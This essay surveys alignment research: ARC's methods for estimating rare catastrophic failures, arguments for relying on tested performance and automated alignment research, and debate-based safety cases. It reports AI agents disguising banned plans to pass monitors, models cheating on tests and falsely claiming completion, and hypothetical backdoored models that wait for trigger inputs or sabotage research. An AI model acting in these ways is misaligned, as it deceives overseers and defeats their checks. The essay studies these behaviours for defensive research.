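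These games are simple, and the Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to play a part. Unlike the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo, they had not been trained to beat a particular Guard. A single rating also can't represent a case in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. If the adversary's games against amateurs put it 2,000 points below KataGo, the formula would predict that it beats KataGo in about one game in 100,000, but it won more than 97 in 100.

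## Can rare failures be estimated without finding them?

All these tests involve running a system and looking for failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote the ELK report, now hopes to calculate how likely a failure is by analyzing the network itself. Developers could then train the network to reduce that probability, even if nobody had ever seen the failure.

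### The catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a form of adversarial training. Developers build a catastrophe detector C, perhaps a group of AI models that investigate each output at length. C gives 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and may be too slow to check every output in ordinary use. An attacker looks for a distribution D of inputs that raises

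p = E over x ∼ D of [C(M(x))],

which is the probability that the model M does something catastrophic. Training adjusts M to lower p.

This scheme has two main weaknesses. A clever model might fool the detector, and p may be too small to measure by running the model. To address the first, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed flagging outputs that look safe for an unusual reason, as when a camera shows a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside to work on estimating p.

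*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) shows why such small probabilities matter with a hypothetical model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it forged newspapers, but it might notice a mistake, such as an unlikely president. Testers who could estimate low probabilities wouldn't need a perfect forgery. They could randomise the president's name and other details, so that at least some of the possible newspapers would convince the model, and then estimate how often it would misbehave.

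### A failure once in a billion inputs

Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three of its internal units fire together. Each fires on one test input in 1,000, independently of the others, so

p = (1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion.

The developers can run a million inputs. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that they see no catastrophe, in which case the rule of three lets them conclude only that p is probably below three in a million. That bound is 3,000 times the true figure. A sample without failures also gives training nothing to penalise.

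But each unit fires about 1,000 times in the same million inputs, often enough to estimate its rate to within about 3 per cent. If the developers know that a catastrophe requires all three units to fire, and that the units fire independently, they can multiply the three rates to estimate p to within about 6 per cent. They can also train against this estimate, since halving any one rate halves p. And they could calculate that the failure rate would rise to one in 1,000 if each unit fired on one input in ten after release.

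The estimate depends on the units firing independently. If the third unit always fired when the other two did, p would be one in a million, and the developers would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe in a million inputs. Their estimate could then be 1,000 times too low.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC calls the knowledge that goes into such an estimate a heuristic explanation or, more recently, a mechanistic explanation. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, and further information can change its conclusion.

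ARC uses a tiny circuit to show how rare failures can be estimated without finding them. The circuit outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, and each x is true half the time. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so if the two were independent, the circuit would output 1 one time in 16. It actually does so one time in eight, because both conditions use x₂. An explanation that accounts for this overlap corrects the estimate.

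ARC believes that whenever a heuristic estimate is wrong by more than chance allows, there is a structural reason like this one. For a large network, the explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm is meant to turn the explanation into an estimate, so no person has to understand it, which is a major difference from most research on interpreting neural networks.

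The algorithm is not allowed to assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose the known structure of a model suggests an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so with 2ⁿ possible inputs it would give an average of 100/2ⁿ. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary model, but a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tries. Under this rule, the developers in the example would also have to work out from the network how often each unit fires, instead of counting.

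### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that an estimate of this kind can always be at least as good as sampling. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with architecture M and parameters θ, where x is a random input and c, the context, picks out the question about the network. For the catastrophe problem, M_θ includes the detector. The matching sampling principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a fixed number of times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

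1. G takes at most about 1/ε² times as long as running M_θ once.
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it follows the rule about unexamined behaviour.

The first two conditions match the running time and expected squared error of sampling, which averages the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs (10,000 when ε = 0.01). If there were only one question, π could simply contain the answer. The context c prevents this because π is too short to list the answers for every c. The third condition has no formal definition, although Hilton says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most cases.

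This is the worst-case form, because it covers every θ, including parameters that an adversary has chosen. In the average-case form, the network's weights are random and are part of c, so there is no θ and no need for an explanation. The estimator only has to do well on average over random networks. Even the worst-case form averages over questions and inputs.

Under the worst-case form, an explanation exists, but there may be no way to find it. ARC therefore has a third version, "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices, takes a similar amount of time and produces a good enough explanation on average. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double. ARC considers it necessary to follow the training because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly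 that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could find the structure by studying the finished network.

Matching sampling is not enough for rare failures. With p at one in a billion and a budget of a million inputs, the second condition allows a typical error of

√(p/1,000,000) ≈ 3.2 in 100 million,

or about 32 times p. An estimator that always answered 0 would do better. ARC's hope is that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The principle doesn't guarantee this.

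### Small language models

In the most direct test so far, Hilton's team at ARC used small, trained transformer language models with one to four layers. They chose a word fragment at random and counted it as a catastrophe whenever the model ranked that fragment most likely to come next. They studied fragments that ranked first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method about as much computation as running the model on 100,000 inputs. They found the true rates separately with about a billion runs.

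ARC's best method splits the model's final internal activity on each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. From 100,000 inputs this gives ten billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

The method did better than ordinary sampling, but worse than two versions of importance sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then corrects for oversampling them. For example, if it draws an input ten million times as often as the original distribution would, each failure on that input counts as one ten-millionth of a failure. Both versions chose which inputs to favour using the model's gradients, which show how changes to the input affect the output.

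For now, searching for bad inputs is the better method on trained models, but it only works if the search can find some. Gradients may not help much if the trigger is a convincing newspaper from 2032, or an input with a particular hash, a digital fingerprint that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The experiments didn't include such triggers, so they don't show whether ARC's method would do better with them.

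### Random products and random networks

ARC then turned to simpler problems that it could analyse mathematically. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) considers averages of the form

E_x[F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x)],

where the c's are random. If each factor is 1 when a certain unit fires and 0 when it doesn't, this is the probability that all k units fire together, as in the three-unit example but without assuming independence. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step it simplifies the result, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average.

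Apart from logarithmic factors, ARC's method roughly matched or beat sampling for random units in a one-layer network and for counting the solutions to random logic puzzles with three variables per clause. It is still behind sampling on a problem involving random grids of zeros and ones.

The strongest result is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. They start with a bell curve distribution of inputs and work out how the weights change it layer by layer. At each layer they track the means, the correlations between pairs of units and sometimes relations among three or four units.

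They prove that, for networks of a fixed depth with n units per layer, their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy as sampling in about 1/n of the time. The proof assumes random weights, a small enough target error, and polynomial activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked relations among four units. On ordinary hardware it often takes longer than sampling even when it needs fewer arithmetic operations, because ARC has done little to optimise the code.

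Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, which they defined as an output above a fixed threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated the probability of events that occur around once in 570,000 with an error under 30 per cent. Sampling at that budget would almost always find no such events. The algorithm outperformed every method they compared it with until the probability fell to roughly one in 50 million. This is good evidence, though only for untrained networks, that a structural estimate can work where sampling finds no events.

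Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also use them as a training objective. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The algorithm relies on a random network's activity being close to a bell curve, so that relations among a few units account for most of its deviation from that curve. Training can make specific relations among many units important. If a catastrophe required 30 units to fire together, an algorithm that tracked relations among at most four could miss it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update an explanation after each step of training, which the center expects to be much harder.

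One idea is to describe a trained network as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, gives some reason to think short descriptions exist, because the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its entire network. But reproducing it this way means repeating the training, so ARC suspects a useful explanation would also have to include longer programs that run faster.

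### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become sceptical of its plan. In his post *Low Probability Estimation*, which has the same title as Hilton's talk, he doubts that good estimates are possible for realistic models. He asks how likely it is that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there.

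He points out that ARC's published results did little to answer this doubt. He had worked on one of them, a mathematical result in a simplified setting, and thought readers should be very sceptical of its practical value. He also counts the language-model experiments as a negative result for ARC's methods. Later results on random networks answer part of the complaint by showing that a structural method can beat sampling by a wide margin. They don't address the ChatGPT question, which is about a trained model that writes one word after another.

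Even a perfect method for estimating rare failures would need a distribution of inputs. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and supposes that each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in eight of every trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and that correlation comes from the people who write them, so even a thorough study of the network might not reveal it.

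According to Matolcsi, ARC's usual reply was that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model knows. He spent a year trying to understand this and still couldn't explain it. If the knowledge in question was the probability a scheming model assigns to having a chance to strike, he thought ARC would be back at the original problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

ARC's current answer is that developers may learn about the world by sampling, because nothing has optimised the world to fool them, but should not trust samples of the model's behaviour, because training has optimised the model to look good. For example, they could count how often unkind prompts are also untrue, then analyse the network to work out how it would respond to such prompts. ARC has spent very little time on the details of this approach.

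Developers could also train the model to lower the estimate, without relying on it as a forecast. Matolcsi finds this more promising, especially with much simpler tools than ARC envisions. It still requires an attacker who can describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to identify a single bad one. The estimate also has to be reliable, or training may lower it without lowering the risk.

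A scheming model could choose a signal for misbehaving that hardly any distribution would include. In an example from Christiano, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any distribution that developers can sample from would give the right factors an astronomically low probability, so the estimated risk would be too small to influence training. ARC proposes describing the distribution indirectly, for example as "inputs that are factors of this number", and having the estimator reason about it without producing an example. Matolcsi knew of no method that could do this.

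The detector C leaves another gap, because even an exact estimate of p excludes any catastrophe that C fails to detect. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what behaviour to reward.

### How far this is from a frontier model

ARC says it is a long way from training frontier models with these methods. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which is trained. In 2026 it launched a contest with the competition company AIcrowd to find better estimators. The contest is also for random networks, and its later rounds offer at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

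Hilton also accepts that a practical method would have to follow a language model through a long series of outputs, rather than from one input to one output, and perhaps through programs that the model runs. He agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back to lead the organisation, Christiano observes that anyone can test GPT-5.6 on randomly generated mathematics problems and count the right answers, but nobody can predict the score by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that a good explanation of such a model exists, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the model. He sees about a 10 per cent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

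The missing step is to find structure in a trained network and give it to an estimator in a useful form. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to solve even simple ones would be a serious warning sign for the agenda.

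## Is tested performance enough while AI systems are not yet adversarial?

Nobody can yet calculate how likely a frontier model is to fail, so developers rely on tests. Some researchers think that this will do as a stopgap, because present AI systems aren't working against their overseers and can help to find something better. Their argument has three premises:

1. Present AI systems don't choose their errors in order to defeat oversight.
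2. Imperfect oversight can still get useful alignment research out of them.
3. That research will be ready before systems arrive that do choose their errors.

If all three are true, developers don't yet need a scheme that meets the worst-case standard, and AI systems can do much of the work of finding one.

Leike made an early version of the argument in *Alignment MVP* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. An MVP, or minimal viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike's is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try more things in parallel. It also doesn't need open internet access, or to reveal everything it knows, as long as it sometimes says something helpful. The following year, Leike and Ilya Sutskever set up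 a team at OpenAI to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability. They hoped to use it to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this route is at least as promising as having people solve the whole problem themselves. An aligned superintelligence could do the job of Leike's research system, so building that system can't be harder than building the superintelligence, though people might still fail at both.

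A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a copy of Leike's post on another site, said such systems were a significant part of why they were optimistic, but thought delegating alignment could fail in "tons of ways". They considered getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly.

### Low stakes and retraining

Tests of average performance are most useful where no single mistake matters much. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if only a large number of decisions can do serious harm. In *Low stakes alignment*, he argues that good average performance is enough in such a setting, as long as the developers keep retraining the system. When the system starts to receive a new kind of input, it may do badly until it adapts to the new data. Its mistakes in the meantime do little harm, so the developers don't have to find every failure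 in advance.

Suppose a research assistant does 2,000 tasks a week and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50 to put right. Mistakes then cost $1,000 a week. The laboratory starts a new kind of project and the error rate jumps to 20 per cent, but each week's retraining halves the excess over 1 per cent. The total number of extra mistakes is at most

2,000 × 0.19 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 760,

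which cost $38,000, however long the project lasts.

Suppose the assistant also advises the laboratory on whether a new model is safe to release, and that wrongly approving one would do irreversible harm. If it errs as often at this as at its other tasks, its advice has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong in the first week of the new project. Retraining it a week later wouldn't undo the harm from a wrong approval. Even at the usual error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten release decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

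Christiano compares his argument to a regret bound, which limits a system's total error but not how bad any one mistake is. Let L_t(m) be the harm that model m would do in decision t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m_t be the model in use at that time. A typical regret bound says that after T decisions,

Σ L_t(m_t) − min over m of Σ L_t(m) ≤ C√T,

where C is a constant. The left side is the extra harm compared with the best single model that the developers could have chosen with hindsight. If C is 1, the extra harm over a million decisions is at most 1,000 units. That is $50,000 if a unit is one of the assistant's ordinary mistakes, but if a unit is a catastrophe, the same guarantee allows 1,000 catastrophes. Stochastic gradient descent satisfies a bound of this type when the losses are convex, or bowl-shaped. Christiano acknowledges that people usually can't prove much of interest for neural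 networks.

Retraining also can't correct mistakes that people mark as right, so a low-stakes setting protects against rare errors but not against errors the judge can't recognise.

Alignment research is hard to classify in these terms. Most of it consists of small tasks, such as writing code or labelling transcripts, where any one mistake does little harm, but the results inform a few large decisions about which models to release. UK AISI's plan for debate accounts for this by applying a stricter rule to research that leaves the sealed data centre.

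### Do present systems choose their errors?

An Anthropic researcher described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for the company's staff. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, or roughly, secretly pursuing their own aims. He also expected that if AI advanced quickly, the first systems able to do top-level research would be fairly similar to those models, and so might not be schemers either. Scheming requires a system to understand its situation, make plans and have long-term goals, but Carlsmith points out that a system can contribute to research by doing limited tasks without long-term goals.

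Findings from 2026 show that models can still be dishonest about a single task. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

Some AI agents doing research have also tried to deceive the systems that monitor them. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose methods for making other models safer, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. But in at least 13 cases, an agent tried to get something forbidden past a monitor, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of these 13 reached the top three on a leaderboard.

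An agent that disguises a banned plan is choosing what to hide with a particular check in mind, so the premise that present systems don't choose their errors to defeat oversight is false if taken literally. The agent doesn't need a long-term goal to do this, and the study doesn't show that any agent had one. The stopgap argument can still work with the weaker premise that attempts to defeat oversight are rare and clumsy enough for people to catch. The 2.4 per cent figure only partly supports this premise, because it leaves out any cheating that the monitors missed. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

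Good behaviour today may not last. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike presents the success of simple training data as the most important lesson of 2025, but he thinks it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

### Research that people can check

Leike's 2022 argument relies on the claim that evaluation is often easier than generation. He finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. He therefore asks what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million.

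The answer depends on how reviewers pick the best ideas. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is a breakthrough, and one in 1,000 looks just as good but has a flaw the reviewer can't see. A million ideas would contain 100 breakthroughs and 1,000 convincing failures, so a reviewer who picked one of them would be right one time in eleven. Generating more ideas wouldn't improve these odds. But if an experiment could expose 99 per cent of the failures, only ten would remain, and the reviewer would be right ten times in eleven.

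Carlsmith divides research by what people can use to check it besides their own judgement. In what he calls "number go up" research, they can see whether a score improves, such as how often a model flatters its users. In research that resembles normal science, people have to interpret the experiments and may disagree about them, but they can test the predictions that follow from each interpretation. He is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds, because people have a strong record of evaluating work in the empirical sciences.

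He worries more about conceptual research, which people have to judge before any experiment or formal proof can help. They can only think and argue, as in philosophy, where disagreements often persist. His examples from alignment include identifying new threats, planning an overall strategy, and the early papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher at the level of top experts mostly by doing more of the experimental work they already do. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on how to check conceptual work, for example by testing new versions of debate. But he accepts that even the first such system needs a safety case, and that combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work.

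Leike expects people to be able to check a human-level AI researcher's work because it is in their own field. But Carlsmith points out that when researchers read a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have less evidence that an AI was trying, so they would have to find more of its mistakes from the paper alone.

Leike reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear test of success, although his team's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that its techniques don't help much because the fuzzy tasks it has correct answers for don't benefit from reasoning. But Leike doesn't think automated research has to wait for a solution. Researchers can already measure progress in many areas, including weak-to-strong training, and they spend only a small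 fraction of their time on decisions based on taste. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues tested automated research on measurable problems. They chose ten alignment failures, including flattery, deception, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data or to have the small model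 copy a stronger one.

The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. This discouraged the agents from improving performance on only some of the benchmarks.

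For all ten failures, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, these methods reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended audits, where another AI invented new situations. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over in this way.

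The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

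Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

The check on general abilities was also lenient, since it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the models may therefore have become safer partly by becoming less useful.

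In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score directly, whereas the main experiments used the audit as a separate test.

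This is good evidence that present systems can do useful alignment research when a benchmark can check the result. As Chen and colleagues recognise, it is much weaker evidence about the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. There is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through much more reinforcement learning on other tasks.

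### Misleading evidence without a deceiver

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next one is safe. The agents and human researchers produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers release the new agents. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research and ask how the estimate could still be badly wrong.

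One way this can happen is through bad judgement about indirect evidence. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted faults. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the new system. An agent may also make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers are more likely to miss such mistakes when they have a lot of AI-written research to check.

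The estimate can also be wrong even when every piece of research is correct, if the people combining the results treat them as more independent than they are. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is scheming. Each paper has an even chance of detecting a scheming model and never raises a false alarm. If the papers are independent and none of them detects anything, the chance that the model is scheming falls to

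0.20 × 0.5¹⁰ / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.02 per cent.

But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case none of the papers could detect scheming. The chance that the model is scheming is then

0.20 × (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.80 + 0.20 × (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1)) ≈ 2.5 per cent,

or about 100 times as high. More papers based on the same theory would hardly help, because they could never bring the figure below 2.4 per cent. A single paper that didn't rely on the theory, and was as good as the others at detecting scheming, would roughly halve it.

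Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight proposals can solve this problem. Most proposals divide a question into parts and assume the answers are easy to recombine. But in a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and experts may disagree about some of the parts.

A reader of Leike's January 2026 post also worried about mistakes that all copies of a model share, and added that fuzzy judgements are hard to isolate. An agent writing research code makes dozens of these judgements, including which results to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which would expose chance results but not an error that all the copies share.

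Human research has these problems too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They give several reasons why AI research would be worse, but they don't measure how much worse. They propose experiments to measure this. In one, a team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. Until someone measures the size of the effect, their argument is a good reason not to rely on a safety assessment just because it looks convincing, but it doesn't show that automated research will usually mislead people.

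### Feedback that nobody can safely collect

Scientists often hold mistaken beliefs for a long time without disaster. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. But developers who wrongly believe that a powerful AI is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

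In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), written for UK AISI's alignment team, Charlie Griffin argues that the most informative way to test something is often to use it and see what happens, but that this can be dangerous. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about patients, while giving it to patients reveals more but could kill them.

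Griffin concludes that automated alignment could fail even if alignment is solvable in principle, because capabilities research has safe feedback and alignment research may not. Someone training an AI to make money could reward it for profits in a simulated market, then in a real one, and finally for increasing the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but even the last could provide some useful information before anything went badly wrong. Research on making AI more capable is similar, because a good idea eventually raises a benchmark score. In alignment, the most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model. The safer alternatives, such as rewarding research that looks good to people, may not measure the right thing.

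How serious this is depends largely on whether lessons from present models apply to much more capable ones. One commenter on the note was encouraged that AI progress had been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Leike likewise expects the transition to automated researchers to be a series of small improvements, so that developers can adapt their safeguards along the way. If they are right, people will have a chance to see which methods have stopped working in each generation and fix them before the next.

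But a small improvement in ability can greatly reduce safety if it lets a system get past its overseers for the first time. Developers would learn from that failure only if they noticed it and could still correct it. Improving systems in small steps therefore helps most when people can find weaknesses in their oversight before a system exploits them.

### Which arrives first?

The stopgap argument also requires alignment research to finish in time. In 2022, Leike wrote that one of the main downsides of his plan was that a system able to help with alignment might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress even more. Much of the day-to-day work in alignment and machine-learning research is the same. He thought companies would automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case his plan wouldn't change the overall pace. By January 2026, he believed AI had begun to improve itself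 and there might not be much time to work out how to align superintelligence.

A simple model shows what matters here. Suppose alignment research takes two years on average and adversarial systems take three years on average to arrive, and that each has a constant chance of happening at any moment. The chance that the research is ready first is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60 per cent.

If AI makes both happen five times as fast, the chance is still 60 per cent. But if alignment research becomes only twice as fast, because people have to check the results, while the other still happens five times as fast, the chance falls to about 38 per cent.

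Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train and a benchmark scored the result. They expect that more serious failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Capabilities research could then progress faster than alignment research because its feedback is easier to get. Carlsmith therefore thinks that slowing capabilities research remains extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research. He considers it extremely dangerous to rush alignment research while AI systems are rapidly improving each other.

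### How would anyone know that the period had ended?

Bowkis and colleagues observe that people now often catch models misbehaving because the models write down what they intend to do or act in obviously deceptive ways. If such signs became less common, the models could have become more honest or better at hiding. The second possibility is harder to rule out because models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them.

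Developers can learn more by also measuring how much their monitors miss. Suppose a monitor finds cheating in 2.4 per cent of an agent's runs and, in a separate test, catches 80 per cent of the cheating that researchers planted. The true rate is then probably about 3 per cent. If the monitor then finds cheating in only 1.2 per cent of the next agent's runs, but catches only 20 per cent of the planted cases, the true rate is about 6 per cent, which is double the first agent's rate even though the monitor found cheating half as often.

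This relies on the planted cases being about as hard to catch as the real ones. If an agent is better at hiding its own cheating than researchers are at planting examples, the true rate could be much higher. A falling catch rate would still be a useful warning, and developers could decide in advance how far it may fall before they stop relying on the monitor.

Researchers could also ask whether a model is able to defeat its overseers, rather than whether it wants to. They would train or instruct a copy of the model to get past the checks, and treat the model as adversarial once the copy succeeded too often. This would be more cautious than waiting for evidence of bad intentions, but it would work only if the copy tried as hard as a real adversary would.

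Tested performance could also stop being an adequate stopgap if automated researchers start to produce safety arguments that people can't follow. People would then be unable to tell good research from bad, even if every agent were trying to help.

If people can't judge an argument, they need better ways of checking it, but if the agents may be scheming, Carlsmith thinks the first response should be to look for a different plan, such as slowing down. As a temporary last resort, he would consider using the agents for research that people can check very thoroughly, while preventing them from doing serious harm in other ways. He is more hopeful about this for experiments than for conceptual work, because an experiment gives people something to check besides the argument.

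## How do proofs and measurements combine in a safety case?

Before a company relies on an AI to do research, even temporarily, someone has to argue that it is safe enough for the job. In aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, such arguments often take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims, and keeps dividing until each one rests directly on evidence, which may be a proof, a test result or expert judgement.

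In 2024, UK AISI considered tests of a model's abilities sufficient for the models of the time, which weren't capable of the most severe harms. Developers of an AI that could do such harm would have to argue that it won't. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work through such an argument. They describe it as the first sketch whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results. They leave boxes blank in their diagram of the argument where nobody has the evidence yet.

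### A research agent that might sabotage its work

In the sketch, an AI company uses two copies of a language model for its own research. One copy, the oracle, discusses ideas with staff and can't run code. The other, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question that would take a person one to three working weeks to answer. The agent runs for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

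The agent could sabotage the company's research by faking data, running misleading experiments or putting false claims in the paper. It could also smuggle out malicious code or escape, but Buhl and colleagues develop only the sabotage argument. The oracle would need a separate argument, since it could try to persuade or blackmail staff.

The developers train the model through prover–estimator debate and keep training it while it works. The safety case makes four main claims:

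1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate below ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Each claim depends on several others, and the support for them varies a great deal:

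| Claim | What has to be true | Support | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good enough debaters of a realistic size exist | Theorem | Training has nothing to find |
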